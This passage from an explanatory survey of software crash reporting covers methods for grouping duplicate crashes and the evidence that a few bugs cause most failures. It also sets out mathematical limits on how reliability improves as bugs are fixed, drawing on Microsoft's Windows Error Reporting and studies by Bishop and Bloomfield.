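| Gnome | 25% | 45% | 50% | 68% |

Each new system beat S3M, but the table can't show which of the two is better, because S3M itself scored about twice as high on NetBeans and Gnome in the second test as in the first. A likely reason is that Shibaev and colleagues left out the easiest cases, reports identical to an earlier one, since JetBrains sorts those automatically. Al Mamun and colleagues did not compare the two systems directly because they could not get the published code of the JetBrains system to work.

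The JetBrains team also tested its system on 886,730 of the company's own reports of program windows freezing because of slow operations. These were divided into 1,361 groups of about 650 reports each. The new system placed 98% of the reports correctly, and every older method placed at least 93% correctly. Shibaev and colleagues suggest that the larger groups or the unusual type of failure made the task easier. The way the groups were defined probably helped too, since JetBrains developers had created one for each distinctive combination of frames. The correct group therefore depended partly on the stack trace itself, so the test shows less about whether reports with similar stacks share a cause.

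A reporting system must also recognise when a crash is new. A system that matches reports too readily hides new bugs in old buckets, and one that matches too rarely splits known bugs across several. One way to measure this is to take pairs of reports, one with a known duplicate and one without, and count how often the system gives the first a higher score. Guessing would achieve 50%. The JetBrains system scored between 71% and 86% on the open-source projects, and dedupT between 89% and 93%, again in different tests.

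### Does a better ranking save work?

To test whether dedupT would help a person sort reports, Al Mamun looked for the bucket matching each of 100 Eclipse reports in two ranked lists, one from dedupT and one from TraceSim. The software hid which method produced each list and alternated their order. Al Mamun compared the type of error and the top ten frames, and stopped after finding a convincing match or checking ten buckets.

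dedupT ranked the correct bucket first for 75 reports, and TraceSim did so for 59. Using dedupT's lists, Al Mamun accepted a bucket for 93 reports, and 89 of those choices agreed with the issue tracker. With TraceSim's lists, 77 of 84 accepted buckets agreed. Working through dedupT's lists took about 120 minutes, compared with 172 for TraceSim's, mainly because there were fewer buckets to open (198 instead of 305).

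The 30% time saving is encouraging, but it comes from one person, who had helped build one of the methods. The times also cover only reading stack traces. A developer might need to look at source code or ask a colleague before confirming a duplicate.

Al Mamun and colleagues also compared dedupT with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024. GPT-4o chose from 20 candidates retrieved by a standard embedding model and put the right Ubuntu bucket first for 43% of reports, compared with 74% for dedupT. Current models are far better than GPT-4o, so this result is a poor guide to how well they would do.

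### Grouping without sorted examples

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) groups crashes using a language model's embeddings, with no training on crashes. For each crashing input, it takes the stack trace, a shorter version without the values passed to each function, and a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects faulty uses of memory. It embeds the three texts, adds the embeddings together and searches for clusters. When several ways of dividing the crashes look about equally good, it chooses the one with the fewest clusters, to save developers work.

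The test used 327,071 stack traces from 14 programs with 50 known bugs. The traces came from two collections, including *Magma* (2020), a set of real programs with real, documented bugs. Each crash was therefore labelled with the known bug that caused it, rather than by someone's reading of a report. The labels still needed correction because some bugs appeared under two names.

Herter and colleagues used two measures, purity and inverse purity. Purity is the share of crashes that come from the most common bug in their cluster, so it falls when a method groups crashes from different bugs together. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that are in the cluster containing the most crashes from their bug, so it falls when a method splits one bug's crashes across clusters.

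| Method | What it compares | Purity | Inverse purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Embeddings of traces and memory reports | 98% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | Stack hashes | 98% | 69% |
| DeFault | Which pieces of code ran | 82% | 97% |
| Igor | Simplified paths through the program | 78% | 83% |

Stack hashing almost never put different bugs in the same cluster, but it created about 25 extra clusters per bug on average, while GPTrace created fewer than one. DeFault's figures come from a version that Herter and colleagues wrote because the original code was not public. All 14 programs are well known, so their code or bugs may have been in the language model's training data, and the model might do worse on a company's private software.

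When a few bugs cause most of the crashes, a grouping method can get a high F-measure and still hide all the other bugs. For the program `xmllint`, GPTrace divided crashes from eight bugs into 22 clusters and scored 68%. Variants of GPTrace that put every crash into a single cluster scored 74%, though a developer would learn nothing from that cluster. They scored well because one bug caused nearly 80% of the crashes and the F-measure gives each crash equal weight.

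### Grouping by the cause itself

Researchers who can reproduce a crash can check for duplicates without relying on the stack. *PatchIsland* (2026), a system that repairs bugs with language models, tries its existing patches on each new crash and counts the crash as a duplicate if one of them stops it. Klees and colleagues used the same idea to establish their ground truth. The method depends on the patch fixing the cause, not just the symptom.

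In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a language model decides whether two crashes share a cause. Software reproduces each crash on fresh virtual machines, and the model compares the evidence and an explanation of the cause with those of earlier crashes. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of how developers find and fix bugs in operating-system kernels, still describes finding the root cause as work for experts, and warns that a language model reasoning from stack traces alone may invent an explanation.

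These approaches need an input that reproduces the crash, and a report from a user's computer rarely contains one. *RETracer*, a 2016 paper from Microsoft by Cui, Peinado and colleagues, describes a system that works without such an input. It starts from the partial memory dump that the user's computer sends and works backwards through the program's instructions to look for the cause. It can handle only some types of crash.

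## How unevenly are failures spread across bugs, and why?

In the 2002 letter to customers, Ballmer wrote that about 20% of bugs cause 80% of all errors, and that 1% of bugs cause half of them. The first statistic matches the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of causes produce four-fifths of effects. Ballmer called the second "stunning". It is more useful to a programmer, because it means that in a program with 1,000 known bugs, fixing the right ten would prevent half of the failures.

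Ballmer did not name the programs or the period the figures covered, or explain how Microsoft had counted the bugs. Chen's *Work Harder, Not Smarter*, a column about Windows, repeats both pairs of figures and attributes them to Microsoft's analysis of Windows Error Reporting (WER) data, also without details. Because the figures are identical, Chen is probably describing the same analysis as Ballmer.

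### Half the reports in under 2% of the buckets

Glerum and colleagues published figures that allow a rough check, taken from the same Office 2010 preview that the WER team used to estimate splitting. For each program, the team ranked the buckets from most reports to fewest and divided the reports into quarters. The table shows what percentage of the buckets each quarter of the reports filled. The last column adds the first two quarters.

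| Program | First quarter of reports | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Buckets holding half of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.057% | 0.268% | 7.95% | 91.7% | 0.33% |
| Outlook | 0.058% | 0.519% | 6.31% | 93.1% | 0.58% |
| PowerPoint | 0.106% | 0.493% | 7.99% | 91.4% | 0.60% |
| Excel | 0.227% | 1.690% | 9.80% | 88.4% | 1.92% |

Half of the reports fell in well under 1% of the buckets for three programs and in just under 2% for Excel. If each bucket were one bug, Ballmer's figure of 1% would be about right.

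The table can also be used to check the 80% figure. For Excel, the first three quarters of the reports filled 11.7% of the buckets. The other 8.3% needed to make up the top 20% are the largest buckets in the last quarter, so they hold at least a proportional share of that quarter's reports, 8.3/88.4 or about 9%. The top 20% of buckets therefore hold at least 77% of all Excel reports. The same calculation gives at least 78% for each of the other programs.

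But WER often splits one bug across several buckets, which can distort the skew in either direction. Chen describes a programmer who found that five crashes and hangs made up more than 60% of the reports for one component. All five came from a single bug, so the failures were even more concentrated than the buckets showed.

Splitting can also exaggerate the skew by filling the tail with buckets that are not separate bugs. This effect could be large for Outlook, where more than half of the buckets held a single report. Of every 1,000 Outlook reports, 100 were alone in a bucket, and all of these belong to the last quarter of 250 reports. The other 150 reports in that quarter shared buckets, so they filled at most 75, and the whole quarter filled at most 175. These buckets made up 93.1% of the total, so there were at most 188 buckets for every 1,000 reports, and 100 of them held a single report.

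If all the single reports belonged in other buckets, as the WER team assumed, removing their buckets would raise Outlook's figure from 0.58% to at least 1.2% and Excel's from 1.9% to at least 2.6%. The skew remains large, but the 1% figure is only approximate.

These percentages also leave out bugs that nobody has reported. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) cites studies that found around 30 bugs per 1,000 lines of commercial software. At that rate, the 35 million lines of Windows XP would contain over a million bugs. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that "1% of bugs" can only mean 1% of the bugs that had caused a report. As more people use a program for longer, they run into more of its rare bugs, and the few common bugs become a smaller percentage of the reported bugs.

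A plain count avoids this problem. In Windows Vista, which had a far larger and more varied group of users than the Office preview, the 500 largest buckets received 65% of all reports.

### Bugs that fail once in 5,000 years

Engineers knew about the skew long before automated crash reporting. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Edward Adams, 1984) studied bugs that customers had reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. Adams, who worked at IBM, treated the failures from each bug as random events with a characteristic rate per unit of running time, and estimated how those rates varied from bug to bug. According to Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, only about 2% of the bugs caused most of the failures.

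The study is also famous for its "5,000-year bugs", but later writers disagree about how common they were. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, writes that a third of the reports concerned bugs expected to cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Hatton also gives a third, and says these bugs effectively never caused a failure. Littlewood puts the share at more than 60%.

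A third is the better-supported figure, because two writers give it and Ladkin states the cut-off exactly. Littlewood may have included bugs that fail somewhat more often. Ladkin also concludes that the rarest third of the bugs cause about a third of a program's failures, which is far too high. For that to be true, every bug would have to fail at the same rate, and 2% of them could not cause most of the failures. Ladkin's "reports" must therefore mean reports of separate bugs, not of individual failures.

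The accounts also differ on what the 5,000 years measure. Ladkin's "operational months" are months of running time, whereas Littlewood describes a bug that appears every 5,000 years across a worldwide population of users. The 5,000 years must be running time, whether on one machine or added up over many. If they were calendar years for all users together, a given bug would have had about a one-in-800 chance of appearing during the six years of the study, and IBM's software would have contained some 800 such bugs for each one that a customer reported. Littlewood's description is correct if it refers to the total running time across all users.

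A customer with one machine would almost certainly never see such a bug. It would cause about two failures a year among 10,000 machines running all the time, and 200,000 among a billion, so WER can count it. In a trial of Microsoft's MSN Explorer browser with 3.6 million users, fewer than 0.18% had two or more failures of any kind in 30 days. Yet Glerum and colleagues report that programmers soon used WER to find bugs in Office and Windows NT that were more than five years old. These bugs caused failures too rarely for anyone to have isolated them in a laboratory.

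*Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery* (Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor, 2011) examines how often customers run into a bug that someone else has already reported. It uses records from four successive releases of a large business program. Miranskyy worked at IBM Canada, but the paper does not name the program, and the researchers scaled the data to keep it confidential. The table shows these rediscoveries in the second year after each release.

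| Release | Rediscoveries per known bug | Bugs rediscovered more than ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 87 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 35 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 19 |

The average bug was rediscovered only once or twice, while a small group of bugs were each rediscovered more than ten times. The true skew may be greater because, according to Miranskyy and colleagues, customers often do not report a known bug when they encounter it again.

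### A few modules hold most of the bugs

The skew in failures is different from the finding that most bugs are in a few modules, the parts of a program that programmers write and manage as units, though people often confuse the two. In 1998 Fenton and Ohlsson published a study of bugs across modules in two releases of a telephone-switching system. Andersson and Runeson repeated it on three other telecommunications projects. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five releases of another telecommunications product and compared the results of all three studies.

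| | Fenton and Ohlsson | Andersson and Runeson | Galinac Grbac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pre-release bugs in the worst 20% of modules | 60% | 63–70% | 63–80% |
| Share of the code in those modules | 30% | 25–39% | 23–32% |
| Share of post-release bugs in the worst 20% of modules | 80–100% in the worst 10% | 80–88% | 58–81% |
| Share of pre-release bugs in modules with no post-release bugs | 77–93% | 13–36% | 2–26% |

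All three studies found that bugs cluster in a minority of modules, and not simply because those modules contain most of the code. But the studies counted each bug once, however many failures it caused. Galinac Grbac and colleagues removed the duplicate reports that a crash-reporting system would count. A module with fifty obscure bugs may cause fewer failures than a module with one common bug, so these results neither confirm nor contradict Ballmer's figures.

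The studies disagree about whether modules with many bugs before release also have many afterwards. In the system Fenton and Ohlsson studied, most of the bugs that testers found before release were in modules where nobody found any later. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary of that study, suggests that a high count before release is more likely to mean thorough testing than poor code. In both replications, however, few of the bugs found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. Andersson and Runeson suggested that some modules are so central to a system that they remain prone to bugs throughout its life.

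Part of the difference might come from how the teams defined "post-release". Fenton and Ohlsson included the first year of operation, Andersson and Runeson included the first months, and Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only the results of tests at customers' sites. But this cannot explain the low percentages in the last study, because data from later operation could only add to the number of modules with known post-release bugs, which would lower those percentages further.

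Testing effort is a more likely explanation, although none of the three teams had data on it. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which two successive projects by the same developers gave inconsistent results. Wu's team attributed this to differences in how much each project had been reviewed and tested. A list of the modules where testers found the most bugs is therefore an unreliable guide to where users will encounter failures, which crash reports measure directly.

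### Why some bugs fail so much more often than others

A bug causes a failure only when the program runs the faulty code under the right conditions. Suppose a school program has a bug that appears only when a teacher exports a class list (one run in 10), the list includes an accented name (one in 20 of those runs) and the disk is full (one in 500 of those). The chance of a failure in any one run is the product of the three, or one in 100,000. A bug that appeared on every export would cause failures 10,000 times as often, even if the programmer who wrote it was no more careless.

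In general, if code lies behind B branches that the program takes with probabilities p₁ to p_B, and the bug causes a failure in a fraction f of the times the code runs, the failure rate λ per run is

λ = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_B × f

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln λ = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_B + ln f

Under the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve, if no single quantity dominates. The logarithms of the failure rates should therefore follow a bell curve, which is what it means for the rates to be log-normal. Mullen made this argument for software in 1998, as Bishop and Bloomfield explain in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003).

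A log-normal distribution has two parameters. The mean of the logarithms of the failure rates, μ, determines the median bug's rate, and their standard deviation, σ, determines how widely the rates vary. With σ = 3, a bug one standard deviation above the median fails e³, or about 20, times as often as the median bug. The roughly 2% of bugs that are two or more standard deviations above the median fail at least 400 times as often. The mean failure rate is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or about 90 times for σ = 3, so most bugs fail far less often than the mean.

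The share of all failures that comes from the most active bugs depends only on σ. The top 1% of bugs cause a share of Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When σ is 0, every bug fails at the same rate, so the top 1% cause 1% of failures. Their share rises to 57% for σ = 2.5, 75% for σ = 3 and 88% for σ = 3.5.

Bishop and Bloomfield first tested the argument with a simulation. They modelled a program as a tree in which every branch divides in two, and drew the probability of each branch uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They calculated how often the program would reach code at various depths. After five branches the distribution was lopsided, but by twenty it was close to log-normal and much wider.

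The natural logarithm of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1, so after B independent branches in the model, the variance is B and the width σ is √B. The heights of the simulated curves agree with this. Bishop and Bloomfield give σ as 0.84√B, apparently because they multiplied by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it.

The correction makes their predictions slightly worse but leaves the main idea intact. They treat a large program as a string of separate trees, because real code often branches and then returns to a central path. With 100,000 branches in 100 equal trees, each tree is about ten levels deep, so σ should be about 3.2. Mullen's fits to seven operating-system products from IBM and another computer maker, Stratus, gave values from 2.56 to 3.51. A single tree would give 4.1, which is too high. The agreement is only modest support, since nobody knows how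 many trees those products contained, or exactly how large they were. But σ grows with the square root of a tree's depth, and doubling the tree's size adds only one level, which helps explain why such different products have similar values.

### A test on a program with 28 known bugs

Bishop and Bloomfield also examined a real program, which the European Space Agency used to calculate settings for antenna arrays. It had over 10,000 lines of code and a documented set of bugs that researchers could put back one at a time. They ran the program on randomly generated inputs and counted how often each block of code ran. For 28 of the bugs, they also measured how often the program's output differed from that of a version with all the known bugs removed. That version still crashed on about 1% of the inputs for reasons they could not identify, so they left those cases out.

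The argument from the tree depends on several assumptions, and the experiment tested three of them:

- **How often code runs.** The rates were roughly log-normal, with σ about 2.4 or 2.5. The fit was poor at the extremes, and more code than expected ran exactly once per input, because it lay on the program's central path.
- **Where the bugs are.** Blocks with bugs ran about as often as other blocks. A statistical test found no significant difference, though with 28 bugs it could have missed a moderate one.
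- **How often faulty code fails when it runs.** The model assumed a constant fraction f, but the measured fraction varied by a factor of about 100 from bug to bug.

Although the third assumption fails, the result can still be close to log-normal if f varies less than the rate at which code runs, since a varying f only adds another factor to the product. The variance of ln f was 0.69. The paper gives 2.4 as the standard deviation of the logarithms of the running rates in one place and as their variance in another, but f varies less on either reading. When Bishop and Bloomfield combined the two measured distributions, the predicted failure rates were close to those of the 28 bugs.

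The second assumption is the most doubtful for other programs. Testers run rarely used code less often, so more bugs may survive there, which would make the tail of rare bugs even longer. Bishop and Bloomfield reply that code review and tests of individual modules work equally well at any depth. Their experiment supports this, but it covers only one fairly small program.

Changing the mix of inputs altered how often individual blocks ran by up to a factor of ten, but σ hardly changed. The way a program is used therefore determines which bugs are common, while its structure keeps the skew about the same. A bug that is common at one company may be rare at another that uses the same program differently.

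Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026) points out that users choose which functions of a program run and provide the input that triggers a mistake. The simulation replaced those choices with random branch probabilities. If users concentrate on a few functions more heavily than those probabilities imply, failures will be spread more unevenly across bugs than the model predicts.

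### Log-normal or Pareto?

Glerum and colleagues write that error reports follow a Pareto distribution. They may only mean that a few bugs cause most reports. In the exact sense of the term, the number of bugs with a failure rate of at least λ is proportional to λ^(−α), where α is a constant, so each tenfold increase in λ divides that number by 10^α.

A log-normal distribution can look like a Pareto distribution over a limited range, but the two differ at both ends. At high failure rates, a log-normal falls off faster and faster, so it allows fewer extremely active bugs. As the rate decreases, the number of bugs in a Pareto distribution keeps rising down to some minimum rate, while the number in a log-normal peaks and then declines. The two therefore imply different numbers of very rare bugs remaining in a program.

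Ballmer's figures seem at first to fit a Pareto distribution better than a log-normal. In a Pareto distribution, the top fraction p of the bugs causes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the failures. If α = 1.16, the top 20% cause 80% of the failures and the top 1% cause 53%, close to the half that Ballmer reported. A log-normal in which the top 1% cause half of the failures has σ = 2.33, and its top 20% cause 93%, well above Ballmer's 80%.

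But this comparison ignores the bugs that nobody has reported. Suppose the rates are log-normal with σ = 3, a typical value in Mullen's fits, and users have reported only the 10% of bugs with the highest rates. Among the reported bugs, the top 1% would then cause 48% of the failures and the top 20% would cause 87%. Two rounded figures from an unpublished analysis aren't enough to distinguish this log-normal distribution from a Pareto distribution.

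Mullen's results are better evidence because they use detailed records of failures over time. Edward Adams had fitted a power law, the type of curve that defines a Pareto distribution, to the IBM data. According to Bishop and Bloomfield, Mullen showed that a log-normal fitted the same data better and also fitted the record of a Stratus operating system well. The branching model gives a reason to expect a log-normal in large programs. A power law might fit better for code behind only one or two branches, because under the model that code has a distribution closer to a power law.

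Miranskyy and colleagues found that neither distribution adequately fitted their counts of rediscovered bugs, so they joined two flexible curves, one for bugs with few rediscoveries and one for bugs with many. In their final comparison of three candidates, this combination fitted best for three of the four releases. However, each curve has four adjustable parameters, so the combination can fit many shapes and does not explain why the counts are distributed as they are.

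Their result is weaker evidence against log-normal failure rates than it appears, because rediscovery counts do not directly measure failure rates. Customers stop adding to a bug's count once they install its fix. The study also uses the counts to predict requests for fixes, which some customers make after only reading about a bug. A log-normal distribution is therefore the best-supported description of how often bugs cause failures, but the number of reports for each bug also depends on who reports failures and when they install the fix.

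## How much reliability does fixing the most common bugs buy?

If 1% of the bugs cause half of the failures, fixing that 1% should halve the failure rate. By its own figures, Microsoft seems to have achieved part of that reduction. In the 2002 letter, Ballmer wrote that error reporting had let the company address 29% of the errors in Windows XP with Service Pack 1, its first large collection of fixes. A service pack for Office XP had eliminated more than half of the errors in that program. Microsoft had also fixed 74% of the crashes that users reported in the first beta, or trial version, of the programming tool Visual Studio .NET. Errors involving other companies' firewall programs had fallen by 67% in nine months.

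Glerum and colleagues describe a later case in more detail. In May 2007, a company that supplied code for the core of Windows began to use Windows Error Reporting (WER). Within 30 days it had dealt with the 20 most-reported problems in its code, and within five months its share of all crashes in the Windows core had fallen from 7.6% to 3.8%. If core crashes from all other causes stayed constant, the supplier's crashes fell by 52% and total core crashes by about 4%.

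WER also found bugs that other methods had missed. Before the release of Windows Vista, programmers fixed over 100,000 bugs found by code-analysis tools, then over 5,000 more that WER had isolated in beta versions. These totals don't show which set of fixes prevented more failures, because the tools also flag mistakes that users might never run into. Every bug that WER isolated had already caused a failure on somebody's computer.

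### Would the failures have fallen anyway?

Microsoft was measuring its own system, and it had no control group, such as a similar program whose developers fixed bugs in a different order. Its teams also had a reason to want lower numbers, because each had to significantly reduce WER reports before releasing a product. Programmers did fix bugs reported by WER more often than those reported by people, but that comparison doesn't measure how often users' programs failed.

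The total number of reports doesn't show whether software became more reliable. Between January 2003 and January 2009 it grew 30-fold, while the number of computers that contacted Microsoft's update service grew 13-fold, so reports per computer more than doubled. Glerum and colleagues nevertheless write that failures per user fell. They attribute the increase in reports to Vista, which reported more kinds of failure than Windows XP and whose users sent 70% to 80% of their reports, compared with 40% to 50% on XP. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a change in the number of reports can come from the reporting system as easily as from the software.

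Failure rates can also fall without a general release of fixes. In *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, Jalote and Murphy (2004) studied a programming tool during its first eleven months on sale, before its maker had issued a service pack. Their figures, scaled to keep the real ones confidential, show 367 failures among 4,618 copies in the first month and 1,058 among nearly 80,000 copies in the eleventh. The rate fell from 0.079 to 0.013 failures per copy per month, a drop of 83%. The maker had offered individual patches, but informal estimates suggest that under 1% of users downloaded them.

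Jalote and Murphy suggest that a copy's failure rate falls after purchase because users learn to avoid whatever makes the program fail, and because they resolve conflicts with old drivers and other software soon after installing it. Their model gives each copy a failure rate of λ₀αⁱ + λ_f in month *i* after purchase, counting the first month as 0. The first term is a temporary excess that is multiplied by α each month, and λ_f is the steady rate that remains. For the programming tool, λ₀ was 0.04, λ_f was 0.008 and α was 0.4, so a customer's failure rate fell to a sixth of its starting value, with most of the drop in the first two or three months. The rates for two more complex products settled even faster, although the model fitted them less well.

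These numbers probably exaggerate the effect, because they come from calls to a support line. A customer who learns a workaround on the first call has little reason to call again, even if the program still sometimes fails. But the same processes would also reduce automatic crash reports, though less steeply. By the time a service pack comes out a year after the program, many users have already learned what to avoid.

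A change in how people use a program can hide an improvement in reliability or look like one. *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2011) reports that Microsoft's reliability team tracked crashes and hangs per machine per day through the trial versions of Vista. Each version appeared less reliable than the one before, even though programmers had made thousands of improvements.

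The team traced this to the testers. In the second beta, 45% of machines ran only one to three programs from outside Windows, and 6% ran ten or more. After the release, 6% ran one to three and 44% ran ten or more. The team used a second telemetry system to measure this, recording how long each machine ran and which programs it used. WER could not have revealed the difference because it collects data only when something fails.

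Xue and colleagues then gave more weight to testers who used their machines as ordinary customers do. The apparent decline in reliability disappeared, and the gap between the crash rates of the last trial version and the finished product shrank from 48.5% to 21.9%. This is good evidence that differences in how testers used their machines had distorted the first measurements. It is weaker evidence that the fixes worked, because the team assumed that reliability had improved and judged its method partly by whether it removed the decline.

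Other software on the same computer matters too. *Extrinsic Influence Factors in Software Reliability* (Bird, Ranganath and colleagues, 2014) covered more than 200,000 Windows users. Programs tended to be less reliable on machines that also had games or file-sharing programs, and more reliable on machines with security programs. A program's failure rate could therefore change because its users installed other software.

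The most convincing evidence that a fix works is a sudden drop in one kind of failure just after an update. In 2007 WER began to receive crash reports from computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer already knew about the flaw but did not know how often it caused crashes. Ten days into the outbreak it released a fix through Windows Update, and two days later the reports had fallen to 20% of their peak. It is unlikely that users all learned to avoid the problem in those two days. Figures suggesting that fixes made whole programs more reliable over months or years are much easier to explain in other ways.

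Evidence from outside Microsoft is limited. Google's crash threshold for Android apps has the advantage of using a rate instead of a count, but it is a target, so it doesn't show how far crash rates fell or whether developers lowered them by fixing the most common crashes first.

### A limit on the failures that remain

Theory can partly make up for the missing experiments. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that if programmers fix every bug that appears, the average failure rate after a given amount of use cannot exceed a simple limit. This limit doesn't depend on the log-normal model, because it holds however failure rates vary from bug to bug.

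Suppose that a bug causes failures at random, at an average rate of λ per hour of use, and that programmers fix it perfectly after its first failure. The chance that it causes no failure in *t* hours, and so remains unfixed, is e^(−λt). An experiment described in *Software reliability* supports the assumption of a constant failure rate. When the experimenters ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs, the times between failures very nearly followed the exponential distribution that a constant rate produces.

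After *t* hours, the bug is in one of two states. Either it has failed and no longer exists, or it is still there and fails at its old rate of λ. Its average contribution to the program's failure rate is therefore

λ × e^(−λt)

The table works this out for four bugs after a million hours of use.

| Failures per million hours while the bug exists | Chance that it is still there | Average contribution per million hours |
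|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

The most active bug contributes almost nothing, because programmers have almost certainly fixed it. The rarest has probably survived, but it seldom fails. The worst bug lies in between. To find it, differentiate λe^(−λt) with respect to λ, which gives

e^(−λt) × (1 − λt)

This is zero when λ = 1/t, so the worst bug is one that fails on average once in the time that has passed. Putting λ = 1/t back into the expression gives a contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No bug can contribute more than this on average, so N bugs together contribute at most

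N/(et)

For a program that starts with 1,000 bugs, the limit on the failure rate after 1,000,000 hours is 1,000/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or one failure per 2,718 hours. The hours can be spread over many users, such as a thousand computers that each run the program for a thousand hours, provided that the programmers learn of the failures and every computer gets the fixes.

Halving the limit on the failure rate requires doubling the total hours of use. To lower it from one failure per 2,718 hours to one per 5,437, users must run the program for another million hours, and the next halving takes two million more.

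The limit applies to the average failure rate, so an actual program can exceed it. If all 1,000 bugs had the worst possible rate, about 368 would survive the first million hours, give or take 15. The true failure rate would exceed the limit by more than 8% about one time in fifty. The average is less informative for a program with a single bug, because that bug has either been removed or is still present.

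Real programs should usually fail less often than the limit, because their bugs do not all have the worst possible rate. In a 2003 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield show that log-normally distributed failure rates lower the limit to N/(√(2π) × σt), where σ measures how widely the rates vary. For σ = 3, a typical value for an operating system, the program with 1,000 bugs would fail at most once per 7,520 hours.

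Someone also has to estimate N, usually crudely from the length of the program. An estimate of twice the true value doubles the limit, while one that is too low can make the program seem more reliable than it is.

### Fixes that are late or faulty

The derivation assumes that programmers fix each bug perfectly after its first failure, which no large company does. Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get* (2010) explains that programmers start with the bugs that have the most reports instead of waiting for a set number. Depending on the program, a bug may need a few hundred reports or hundreds of thousands to rank near the top.

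Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, allow for delay with a number *d*, the average number of failures before programmers correct a bug. If each failure has a one-in-*d* chance of leading to a fix, the limit becomes

Nd/(et)

With *d* = 1,000, the program that failed at most once per 2,718 hours may fail as often as once every 2.7 hours. Bringing the limit back to one failure per 2,718 hours takes a billion hours of use. If programmers instead wait for exactly *d* reports of every bug, the limit on the failure rate is somewhat higher, but it never exceeds *Nd*/*t*.

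A system like WER can collect data from a billion hours of use quickly, since a million computers need to run for only a thousand hours each. At that scale, the limit is how fast programmers can fix bugs. Suppose that Windows contains a million bugs and that a billion people use it for one hour. With *d* = 1, the formula again gives a failure rate of at most one per 2,718 hours, but only if programmers have fixed every bug that appeared during that hour and distributed the fixes.

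A fix also helps only the users who install it. Nearly half of the Windows core crashes that users reported in 2009 came from bugs that Microsoft or a supplier had already dealt with, at least in theory. Automatic updates shorten the delay before users install a fix, as the two-day drop in the processor crashes showed.

Some fixes introduce new bugs. The hours that users spent on the old version don't limit how often a new bug can cause failures, because that version didn't contain it. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* describes how the failure rate can then follow a saw-tooth pattern, jumping after a bad change and falling as programmers fix the bugs it introduced.

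New features have the same effect on a larger scale. If programmers add *b* new bugs per million hours of use and correct each one after *d* failures, the program will in the long run fail up to *bd* times per million hours. That rate falls only if they add fewer bugs or correct them after fewer failures.

Glerum and colleagues found signs of this in drivers, the programs that connect Windows to devices and other low-level services. They compared crashes from different classes of driver on Windows XP in March 2004, 2005 and 2006. They had no measure of total use, so they divided each count by the number of crashes that faulty hardware caused in the same period, assuming that hardware failed at a constant rate.

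On this measure, crashes fell every year for all classes except anti-virus and storage drivers. The researchers could not explain the result for storage drivers. They attributed the anti-virus result to constant rewriting, since makers of anti-virus programs are under pressure to add features, while a typical driver changes mainly when its maker corrects an error. They acknowledge that the comparison is informal, but it fits the arithmetic. Windows as a whole was also changing quickly, with suppliers releasing an average of 25 new drivers and 100 revised ones every day in 2005.

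### Bugs that hide other bugs

The limit also requires that removing one bug leave the failure rates of the others unchanged. Suppose a programmer changes `average` in the school program to return the words "no marks" for an empty class, but `print_class` crashes when it receives words instead of a number. The bug in `print_class` had a failure rate of zero while `average` crashed first, and it starts causing failures once `average` is fixed.

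The hours of use before the fix gave programmers no chance to find the second bug, so the calculation should exclude them for that bug. One hidden bug makes little difference among a thousand. But a bug that stops a program early in its run could hide many others, and users would then see new crashes after a correct fix.

If the same input triggers two bugs, the program fails once, but the formula counts two failures. The actual failure rate is then lower than the sum, and the limit still holds.

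### When people use the program differently

The third assumption is that the pattern of use stays the same. Bishop calculates what can happen when it changes, using a tiny program with three blocks of ten lines each. The first block always runs, followed by either the second or the third. During testing, the second block runs 99% of the time and the third 1%, but after release users choose each half the time.

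Bishop assumes that a bug is equally likely to be in any line and that it fails in proportion to how often its block runs. The first block still runs every time, so its factor is 1. The second runs about half as often as before (0.5/0.99), and the third runs 50 times as often (0.5/0.01). The average of the three factors is

(1 + 0.505 + 50)/3 = 17.2

The limit on the failure rate therefore rises about 17-fold on the day of the release, even though the code is unchanged. A limit of one failure per 2,718 hours, for example, would become one per 158 hours. If the testers had used the second and third blocks equally, the average factor would have stayed at 1 for any later split between them. Testing that covers rarely used code protects against changes in use, though Bishop finds that loops and shared functions make perfectly balanced testing impractical in real programs.

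Field data from a commercial device called a teleswitch show a possible example. Its reliability grew over years of use, broadly as the theory predicts, but dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year. Bishop suggests that the device had just moved from trials to full operation. He estimated the total number of bugs by adding 50% to the number eventually found, so the comparison with the theory is not a true forecast.

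The Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) retests programs that AI coding agents wrote for a study by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, changing only the inputs. Each program examines a set of points from a simulated radar and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. In the original tests, every position within the radar's range was equally likely, while the new tests made some positions more likely than others.

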